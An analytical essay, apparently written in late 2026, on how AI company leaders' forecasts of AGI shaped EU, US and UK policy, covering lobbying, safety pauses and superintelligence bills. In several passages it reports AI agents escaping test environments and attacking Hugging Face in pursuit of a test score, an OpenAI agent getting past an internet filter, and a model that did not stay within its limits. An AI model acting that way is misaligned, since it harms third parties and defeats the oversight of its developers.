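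Including Bengio would have complicated the letter's argument, since he doesn't run an AI company. But he has written that nobody can predict when AGI might arrive, so he is an odd source to cite for "next year". The scientists asked too much when they contrasted the forecast with formal proof, because nobody can prove a forecast of this kind, but their request that von der Leyen seek impartial scientific evidence was reasonable.

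The claim seems to have become firmer as it was repeated. Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer. If this was one of the statements the Commission used, "could" became "we expect", and the caveat that it might take much longer was dropped. The critics' side also made von der Leyen's claim stronger. She said AI would *approach* human reasoning, but MLex's summary had her saying it would *reach* it, and Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, described her remark as one about superintelligence, a word that doesn't appear in the speech.

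Her comparison between 2050 and 2026 may also have mixed two kinds of source. The year 2050 is close to the dates that researchers gave in AI Impacts' surveys, but those dates moved by only about a decade from one survey to the next. The 24-year drop is easier to explain if the first date came from researchers and the second from company heads.

A Commission spokesperson replied to the letter that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, and that responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. This is easier to defend than what von der Leyen said, and it was all her argument needed. In the same passage of the speech, she had said it was impossible to know where innovation would lead by the end of the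 next budget. If so, there is good reason to keep some money uncommitted without predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

The ICCL then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that at least one link in the Commission's reply had come from ChatGPT, as RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports. An official may only have used the chatbot to look something up, but that would still be a poor way to check a claim by the head of the company that makes it.

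### What the claim changed

Von der Leyen would almost certainly have asked for a flexible budget anyway. When she presented the proposal in July 2025, she defended flexibility by citing a string of crises in which the EU had struggled to find money quickly, Euronews (2025) reported. The proposal, which covers 2028 to 2034, would merge 52 spending programmes into 16 and leave part of the money unallocated. EU leaders still hadn't agreed on it when they met on 26 November 2026, according to Libnanews' *European Council*. So the forecast has not yet affected any spending through that budget, and if the flexible parts survive, wars and tariffs will explain them at least as well as AGI does.

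The European Commission launched InvestAI, the EU's largest AI investment plan, in February 2025, before von der Leyen's speech in May. InvestAI is meant to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including a €20 billion fund for very large data centres. The Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) followed in April. Von der Leyen's remark can't have caused either plan, but the expectation behind it might have. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) quotes a line from the April plan predicting that the next frontier models would bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". Kris Shrishak works for the ICCL and signed the letter, and Abeba Birhane runs a laboratory on AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin.

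Shrishak and Birhane also try to estimate what such beliefs about AGI cost taxpayers. Their figures include about €7 million over three years for the Commission's in-house chatbot project, and nearly €200 million that the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services between 2020 and 2024. Neither figure is good evidence, because the first is small for the Commission and the second covers years in which few officials had heard of AGI. They are more persuasive about the EU's aim of tripling data centre capacity within five to seven years, since data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. But a government could want data centres for reasons unrelated to AGI, such as depending less on American firms. To show that AGI influenced the target, a critic would need drafts or minutes in which officials chose a larger one because they expected AGI.

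AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* alleges that talk of existential risk has affected rules. It says that von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement in a September 2023 speech, praised voluntary rules designed by American companies a few seconds later, and within months was pushing to weaken the AI Act. The link between the speech and the weakening of the Act is less clear. The Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk duties in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, and its stated reasons were competitiveness and simpler rules.

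### The forecast at the end of 2026

Von der Leyen's forecast has held up better than the scientists' description of it as inaccurate. Astra can solve mathematical problems that very few people could attempt, though it does much worse at automating multi-step workflows. The forecast came true if "approach human reasoning" means matching people on many hard problems, but that is much less clear if it means reasoning through whatever a competent employee has to deal with. Von der Leyen didn't say which she meant, so nobody can call the forecast simply right or wrong.

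A roughly correct forecast doesn't make company heads a reliable source. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Amodei was right to expect a dramatic change but seems to have predicted it too early, even for his own company. Officials who want to use such predictions could keep a record of them and discount each executive's claims based on how accurate the earlier ones were.

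In her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2026, von der Leyen again relied on company heads. She said the chief executives of the most advanced companies had told the EU "it is time to slow down on the self-recursive models" (Eunews, *AI and climate*, 2026), meaning models that help to build better versions of themselves. According to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026), she didn't name the executives, and she argued that governments had no reason to be vaguer about the danger than the people developing the technology.

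This time she also had other evidence, because AI agents had broken out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face. But her main response was to invite the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their own efforts to slow down. She also announced work with Canada and Britain on testing models, which would eventually give the EU evidence other than the companies' claims.

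Although Von der Leyen believed the companies' forecasts, she said Europe could get the most value from frontier technology without developing it, as Soares and Jahangir (2026) point out in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*. They call this a major shift from 2025, when European AI was supposed to be essential to the continent's independence.

### Other routes into government

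**Testimony** is the most visible route. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. In September 2026 he and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, the Associated Press reported. One advantage of public testimony is that other people can answer it. Gary Marcus, for example, testified alongside Altman at the Senate hearing.

**Open letters** can give politicians a sentence to quote, as the extinction statement did for von der Leyen. The Center for AI Safety published the statement. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic only signed it, though AlgorithmWatch describes them as its publishers. Their names probably helped it spread, but it isn't simply a company document.

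**Advisory posts** bring industry figures into government. In 2026 von der Leyen chose Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of the German engineering company Siemens, as the EU's envoy for industrial AI. Forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament questioned the choice, according to Bertuzzi's *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026). In The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), a group of organisations asked the Commission to cancel the appointment, arguing that nothing could remove the conflict of interest. Hagemann Snabe's subject is AI in factories, so the case shows how an advisory post gives industry access to government, but it doesn't show that claims about AGI reached government this way.

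**Fellowships and think tanks** are less visible. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), the Politico journalist Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying through another organisation for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation had long worried about existential risk from AI and had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Defenders of such programmes say that Congress has few technical staff and can't easily pay for more. Both descriptions can be accurate. A fellow may know a great deal about AI and take no instructions, yet have got the job because the funder cares about one kind of risk more than another.

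**Lobbying** over the text of a law often differs from what a company says in public. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), by TIME's Billy Perrigo, describes a paper that OpenAI sent to European officials in 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 weren't high-risk in themselves, so the strictest duties shouldn't automatically apply to them. When the article appeared, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, was touring the world calling for AI regulation. The final AI Act did not treat all general-purpose systems as high-risk.

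Control over **access to models** gives a company influence because officials need that access. In May 2026 Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to learn more about Anthropic's Mythos model and ask for access to it, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). OpenAI had already offered access to its GPT-5.5 model, and the Commission publicly welcomed the company's "transparency", Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) reported. A regulator that has to ask a company for access, and thanks it for agreeing, is in a weak position to criticise it. The Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which began that summer, should make it less dependent on companies' goodwill.

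Companies also reach officials by selling them products. In a guide for public service organisations, the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026) argues that calling a product "AI" is a rhetorical move meant to bring AGI to mind. That may be too suspicious, since people called spam filters AI long before companies sold AI to governments as a step towards AGI. It's still good advice for an agency to ask what a product does.

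### The argument from interest

Critics often say that AI companies promote AGI because it serves their interests. This combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others:

- Talk of AGI attracts capital.
- It makes the companies indispensable as advisers.
- It steers regulation towards rules they can live with.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves uses "deep hype" to mean promises so large and long-term that they can keep attracting investment for years without anyone being able to say they have failed. Unlike an ordinary product, which has to work by its launch date, AGI can always be a few years away. He argues that this uncertainty helps attract investors because they can't rule out an enormous reward. He also argues that the resulting story presents regulation as obsolete and private companies as the natural guardians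 of the future.

The companies' valuations fit this account. Fortune called Anthropic a $900 billion company in May 2026, and in September Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to Reuters. Press reports in August and September put OpenAI's annual revenue between $40 billion and $70 billion, so investors would be paying 20 to 35 times its revenue. Investors who pay that much expect the company to grow, but they needn't expect AGI, because revenue that had at least doubled since 2025 would attract investors in any industry.

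In its letter, the ICCL pressed the second claim, about advisers, hardest. It warned that relying on executives undermines the Commission's ability to judge AI companies just as it has to regulate them. James O'Sullivan argues more broadly in *The Politics of Superintelligence* (2025) that predictions of an all-powerful machine give authority to the people who make them, since they seem to understand what is coming and everyone else has to prepare on their terms. The AI Now Institute's phrase for AGI, "the argument to end all arguments", describes the next step, in which a government stops asking whether the technology is worthwhile because the promised result would outweigh any drawback.

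If AGI would be unlike any earlier technology, people who know how governments regulated earlier technologies have less to contribute, and the people building it have more. But officials would depend on AI companies even without talk of AGI, because the companies know the most about their models, just as drug companies know the most about their drugs. Drug regulators deal with this by demanding trial data and employing people who can assess it. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra are a step toward this, though developers still decide much of what the institute sees.

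In *The Myth of AGI*, Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, argues that the idea of AGI rests on mistakes, such as supposing that machines will develop goals and a will to survive, and that superior intelligence would automatically bring power over physical resources and institutions. He thinks a government that makes these mistakes will write rules for machines that don't exist when it should be governing how people use computers. Whether he is right depends on what the machines are like, not on whether executives profit from the idea of AGI. The July break-ins don't refute him, since the agents were pursuing a test score and not their own survival, but they do show that a system can do harm by pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.

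Critics who suspect the companies' motives can point to licensing, which Altman recommended to the Senate. Suppose a licence costs $10 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork. That would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, and 20% for a start-up with $50 million. The large company could reasonably want the rule despite the cost, because it would hurt smaller competitors more.

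AI companies have since taken mixed positions on regulation. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, although the bill addressed the catastrophic risks that Altman had warned about. Anthropic said after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and in 2025 it endorsed SB 53, which mostly made compulsory what Anthropic was already doing. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, according to Reuters. Anthropic could have endorsed SB 53 because the bill was sensible or because it was cheap to comply with. Both were true, so the endorsement is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers, whereas a large company that wanted to burden start-ups would ask for the opposite.

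### What the companies did when it cost them

In 2026, AI companies that warn of danger sometimes paused their own work, which counts against the view that the warnings are only marketing. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

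On 20 September an agent that OpenAI was training got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

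A company gives up more by shelving a finished model than by signing a statement, and it also makes a different kind of admission. Warning that a future product might become too powerful to control partly advertises how powerful it will be, while admitting that a present product doesn't reliably do as it is told gives customers a reason not to trust it. The theory that such warnings are marketing predicts the first statement much better than the second.

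The pauses have other possible explanations, though. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, a senator had opened an inquiry, and the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the industry. Any firm in that position might hold back a product that could cause another incident, whatever its executives believed about AGI. OpenAI also began releasing the original Astra on 3 September, less than a week after lifting its hold on the large training run. Investors seem not to have minded the pauses, since the report of the $1.4 trillion valuation appeared the day after news that OpenAI was shelving the new model. The pauses are therefore good evidence that the companies took the failures of their current models seriously, but weaker evidence of what their executives think about extinction.

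Individual employees give clearer evidence, because they have less to gain. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill all humans, and left before his equity had vested, NDTV reported. He gave up shares in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. On 5 October, current and recently departed employees of AI companies voiced alarm at a New York City Council hearing, according to KSAT. These warnings do not show that the employees are right, but they are hard to explain as attempts to raise share prices.

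### Sincere and profitable

A warning can be honest and still make money for the person who gives it. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in 1983, using the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists argued publicly for these laws because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers supported them because they could sell more when the shops were shut. An AI executive can have both kinds of motive. Altman, for example, may believe that a dangerous technology needs licences and also see that OpenAI could get one.

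The pursuit of profit can also affect which beliefs about AGI are common in the industry. People who think AGI is near are more likely to start AI companies, and investors looking for enormous returns are more likely to fund them. The founders then hire people who agree. By the time a minister consults the industry, most of those who thought AGI was a fantasy have gone to work on something else. The answers the minister gets will together overstate how much experts agree, even if each one is sincere. Governments can correct for this by also asking people who weren't selected for that belief.

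Since motives are so mixed, it is more useful to look at what officials did with the advice. Regulatory capture means regulation shaped to serve the firms it is meant to restrain, and it should leave different traces from ordinary expertise:

| What to examine | Ordinary expertise | Capture |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Officials check company claims with people who don't profit from them | Officials rely on the companies |
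| Changes to a draft law | Officials give reasons that outsiders can test | Company wording appears without a reason |
| Costs | Everyone who creates the same risk has similar duties | Rivals pay more, with no gain in safety |
| Company support | The company accepts specific duties that cost it something | The company favours regulation in general and opposes most actual bills |
| Disagreement | Officials sometimes act against the companies' wishes | They hardly ever do |

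No single row is enough to answer the question. Officials may copy a company's wording because it is better drafted, and a company may oppose a bill because the bill is bad. Answering the question requires the lobbying papers, the successive drafts and the officials' reasons, which is why Perrigo's article about the AI Act was more informative than speculation about what Altman really thinks.

Von der Leyen's forecast does poorly on the first row because the Commission relied heavily on people with a financial stake, which emerged only through an information request. It does better on the other rows. Amodei's and Altman's companies both build general-purpose models, so if they had captured the Commission, it would likely have relaxed the rules for those models first. Instead, in 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems while it began to enforce those for general-purpose models.

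## How alarm, rivalry with China and backlash affect legislation

A minister who makes a claim about AGI in a speech still needs legislators to pass a bill, and they have competing bills, elections to win and little time. Alarm about AI can revive a stalled bill, and talk of national security can move decisions away from the usual committees. Legislators who believe in AGI may oppose regulation because they fear China, and extreme claims can unite opponents who otherwise have little in common.

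### Alarm helps bills that already exist

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that a new policy usually needs three things at once: a problem people are paying attention to, a proposal somebody has already worked out, and politicians with a reason to act. He called the period when all three are present a policy window. It soon closes, because attention moves on or officials feel they have dealt with the problem. Alarm can draw attention to a problem within days, but drafting a good bill takes longer, so alarm mostly helps people who have already written one.

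Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most advanced AI models, in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Hugging Face had disclosed a week earlier that AI agents had attacked it, but work on the bill began before that disclosure. Obernolte and Trahan had published a draft by 4 June, six weeks before the disclosure, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The bill would make developers report incidents and submit to independent audits. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

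In mid-September some House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the coming recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Although a bill was ready, there was still no clear consensus by early December on what a federal law should contain.

People who want lighter rules can also rush when they have little time left to act. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, House Republicans hoped to pass the summer's bill before the new members arrived on 3 January. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) describes this as an attempt to lock in weak regulation.

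### Security framing changes who decides

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A leader presents an issue as a threat to survival, and if the audience agrees, the leader can justify measures that bypass ordinary politics. Warnings of human extinction are well suited to securitisation, whether or not the people who give them want it.

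In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is better evidence than most of what critics of the AGI debate cite to show that one concern can displace another, though the institute's new priorities included crime and weapons as well as loss of control.

On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was at a "tipping point" and could soon improve itself with little human involvement. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also said he would put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, but he also relied on a briefing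 from the AI Security Institute. The institute called itself "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, and Burnham told the committee about this uncertainty.

US President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force began by telling AI companies to report incidents.

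There are good reasons to involve heads of government and intelligence officials. A prime minister can make several departments cooperate, and an intelligence agency can handle details of a model's hacking ability that nobody should publish. But an intelligence director has no particular reason to care about a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring program. The public also sees less of what these offices decide.

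Framing AI as a security issue doesn't always bring funding. The American centre that tests advanced models gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The bill that House Republicans hoped to pass would raise the American centre's funding to $100 million.

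Security framing can also help a measure become law by getting it into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In November 2026 members of both parties tried to add limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, with support from both parties' House leaders. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the push gained strength from a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. So the AI measure that seemed most likely to pass before January would restrict chip sales to China but do little about what American companies build.

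### The race with China

Someone who believes AGI will give its first owner a decisive advantage can conclude either that everyone should slow down or that their own country must build it first. Two summits show how far governments moved from the first conclusion towards the second.

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". France hosted the next big gathering of leaders in Paris in February 2025, called it the AI Action Summit and used it to announce investments. Vice-President JD Vance told the audience that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries, including China, signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain said the statement was too vague about global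 governance and didn't do enough on national security.

Leaders continued to believe in powerful AI between the two summits. Amodei, who thought it might arrive as early as 2026, called Paris a missed opportunity. But the American government had changed, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to the best American ones at an apparently low cost. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins had already observed in *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) that tension between the United States and China was strengthening arguments for rules that favour faster innovation.

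The same reasoning shaped American policy on state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Urgency was now being used to argue for fewer rules. Matt Schruers, who runs the technology trade group CCIA, said the request "underscores the urgency of advancing U.S. leadership", Broadband Breakfast reported.

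Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned of three dangers in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). Talk of an AI race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it discourages cooperation and may provoke a real race. An actual race gives developers a reason to neglect safety and raises the risk of conflict. If somebody wins, the winner may have far too much power over everyone else.

Talk alone could start a race. Suppose that two governments each value mutual restraint at 10 and racing at 6, and that a government that slows down alone gets nothing. If a government thinks its rival will slow down with probability *q*, restraint is worth 10*q*, so it should slow down when *q* is above 60%. A few hostile speeches that lower *q* from 70% to 50% would make it race, even though both governments would have preferred mutual restraint.

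But this depends on the governments valuing mutual restraint most. If winning the race alone were worth 12 instead of 6, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and milder speeches wouldn't help. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's advice to avoid race language is most useful if leaders think that nobody would really win, perhaps because the winner couldn't control its own system. Leaders who expect to control their system have a reason to race whatever language is used, and probably only an agreement they can check would change their minds.

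Rivals can also be wrong about who is ahead. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but the United States turned out to have more long-range missiles.

### Who opposed SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is the usual example of extreme claims provoking a backlash. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and hire auditors every year. The state could have sued a developer whose model contributed to a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

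Opponents of the California AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed had different reasons for objecting. OpenAI was one of many Silicon Valley companies that resisted it, as Gluck (2024) noted in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. The company wanted the federal government to make such rules and warned that engineers might leave California. Meta and many academics feared that developers would be liable for what other people did with openly published models. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li thought the bill would hurt university research. Nancy Pelosi called it "well intentioned but ill-informed", according to Gizmodo's *California Governor Vetoes AI Bill Aimed at Preventing Catastrophic Harms*. Representative Zoe Lofgren, another California Democrat, complained that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected proven ones such as discrimination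 and deepfakes.

Lofgren's objection is the one that fits the backlash theory, because it let people who cared about present harms oppose the bill alongside companies that wanted no liability. Wiener evidently saw this danger, because he kept insisting that the bill was about ordinary crimes. He told KQED that people were already trying to shut down power grids and build chemical weapons, and that it was "not science fiction at all".

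The other objections would have applied to almost any bill with the same duties, however calmly its supporters had argued. The supporters were a mixed group, including Elon Musk, Hollywood actors and employees of AI companies. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected that the bill regulated models by their size and ignored how people used them. Wiener replied that Newsom was calling the risks urgent while asking for caution.

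The events after the veto suggest that SB 1047's duties mattered more than the rhetoric around it. Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and by February it contained SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing centre. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the experts published that June, favoured transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In July, Wiener added requirements for published safety plans and incident reports, which SB 1047 had also contained. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The final version left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, annual audits and special liability for catastrophes, but it still addressed catastrophic risk. If talk of catastrophe had been the main problem, SB 53 should have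 met the same resistance.

Wiener said after the veto that the debate had "dramatically advanced the issue of AI safety", according to a press release from the California State Senate. He had an interest in saying so, but SB 53 partly supports his claim.

### Proposals to ban superintelligence

By 2026 legislators were proposing laws that went much further than SB 1047. The campaign for a ban began before that year's incidents. In late 2025 a coalition of scientists, religious leaders and politicians called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and a scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. In February 2026 the British peer Lord Hunt urged his government to seek an international moratorium. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt pointed out that Hassabis had said he would support a pause if other companies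 and countries joined.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain on 8 September 2026. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham in a letter to support the bill and seek a treaty (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill and published the letter. The government said the bill was not the right approach, and backbench bills rarely become law without its support.

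The British bill avoids arguments about intelligence by defining superintelligence by its effects. Under the definition quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), a superintelligence is an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. This describes what people fear, but a regulator can't easily test for it, since the proof would be that the regulator had lost its own power. The bill therefore also restricts "precursors", the resources that developers might use to build such a system. The bill's practical effect would depend almost entirely on how officials defined precursors.

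Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an American ban on superintelligence the same month, along with a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured computers without permission, and to keep running when someone tries to shut the system down. If any one of these abilities were enough, the agents that broke into Hugging Face would already qualify, so the ban's scope depends on how the bill combines them. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations until a federal review process existed, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The EU uses the same threshold to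 require tests and reports.

According to the backlash theory, such proposals should have made moderate bills harder to pass. Sociologists have also described the opposite, a "radical flank effect", in which an extreme demand makes a milder one look reasonable. Representative Ro Khanna signed a letter against SB 1047 in 2024 but co-sponsored the Sanders ban two years later. Wiener won a seat in Congress. At least in these cases, more extreme proposals didn't drive politicians away, though by then they had also seen more capable AI and the break-ins of July.

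### July to December 2026

After the July incidents, people who feared loss of control had concrete examples to cite. An open letter from employees of AI companies added to the alarm. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer and might within six to 12 months be able to lead a swarm that could take over the whole internet, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed his call to slow down. Geoffrey Hinton told Congress that it had "maybe a year".

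The warnings met resistance at once. Some Republicans doubted the industry's motives. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded to Amodei's essay by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026).

Yet within about two weeks both governments had moved a little. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement called it simply an AI dialogue. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits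 and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, so Trump could sign it without accepting that the government should restrain anyone.

In the midterm elections on 3 November, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Congress then took several steps on AI but passed no law on the most advanced models. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte did not sign on to. The original would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, but the new version would let stricter state laws stand.

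Two other bills appeared around the start of December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare all three:

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR | Independent organisations | No release without government approval |
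| SAFE | Government staff inside the companies | Binding standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of the bills would override stronger state laws. Only SAFE had a Republican sponsor, and most of it would take effect 18 months after becoming law. Hashim and colleagues, who favour strong rules, call that "a very, very long wait".

On 3 December the companies that had signed the White House's AI accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In Britain, Davies (2026) reported on 18 November that the Welsh MP Ben Lake would open the House of Commons' first debate on regulating advanced AI, in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*.

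### What moved policy

The dates help to rule out some simple explanations:

| Step | Date | What had recently happened |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER draft | By 4 June | The July incidents were still to come |
| FRONTIER introduced | 23 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| White House accord | 29 September | Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September |
| FRONTIER revised in favour of the states | 19 November | Democrats won the midterms on 3 November |

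The FRONTIER Act and the campaign for a ban both existed before July, so the incidents can't have produced them, but they probably brought both a bigger audience. Mondaq attributes the growing calls for a slowdown to the break-ins and to British research on models that break the rules of their tests. A comparison with 2023 also suggests that incidents matter. That year, the pause letter and the extinction statement caused plenty of alarm without any event like the July attack. A summit and an executive order followed, but no detailed federal bill to license advanced models or put government testers inside AI companies came close to the proposals of December 2026. However, the models of 2023 were much weaker, which could by itself explain the difference.

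The main evidence that rhetoric influenced policy is the accord, which came 17 days after Amodei's essay and included the kind of outside scrutiny he had asked for. But OpenAI had another accident with an agent on 20 September, the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the industry, and an election was five weeks away. Any of these could have made a voluntary agreement attractive to the companies or to Trump.

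Electoral pressure looks like the best explanation for the revised FRONTIER Act, because the election gave Trahan's party control of the next House and made her less dependent on Obernolte. But the election may only have strengthened a trend, since the industry had already been losing the fight over state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on such laws.

It is also unclear what voters wanted. In one exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring, but the question combined the two subjects. Voters also approved dozens of local measures against data centres, which Landes attributes mainly to utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. People with those complaints may have no opinion on superintelligence. A September poll is more relevant, since 64% of Americans said in it that AI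 was developing too fast, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Politicians could read that poll before the election, so some may have changed position in September because they expected to lose votes in November.

Britain is a rough comparison because it was exposed to the same incidents and essay but had no general election that autumn. Its government refused the ban in September, but by the end of November the prime minister was warning of a tipping point. So a government can change its position without an election, although Britain also had its own incident, a cyberattack on the department that pays benefits, which Burnham said AI tools had made possible.

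Dates alone can't separate the effects of the incidents, the warnings and the election, because they overlapped. The incidents made the warnings more believable, the warnings shaped how voters understood the incidents, and candidates talked about both. To separate their effects, a historian would need the successive drafts of the bills, with notes on why each clause changed, and the private polling that party leaders saw. The most plausible reading so far is that the incidents made strong bills respectable and the election gave politicians a reason to write them. The September speeches seem to have produced mainly promises.

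### Warnings with a date

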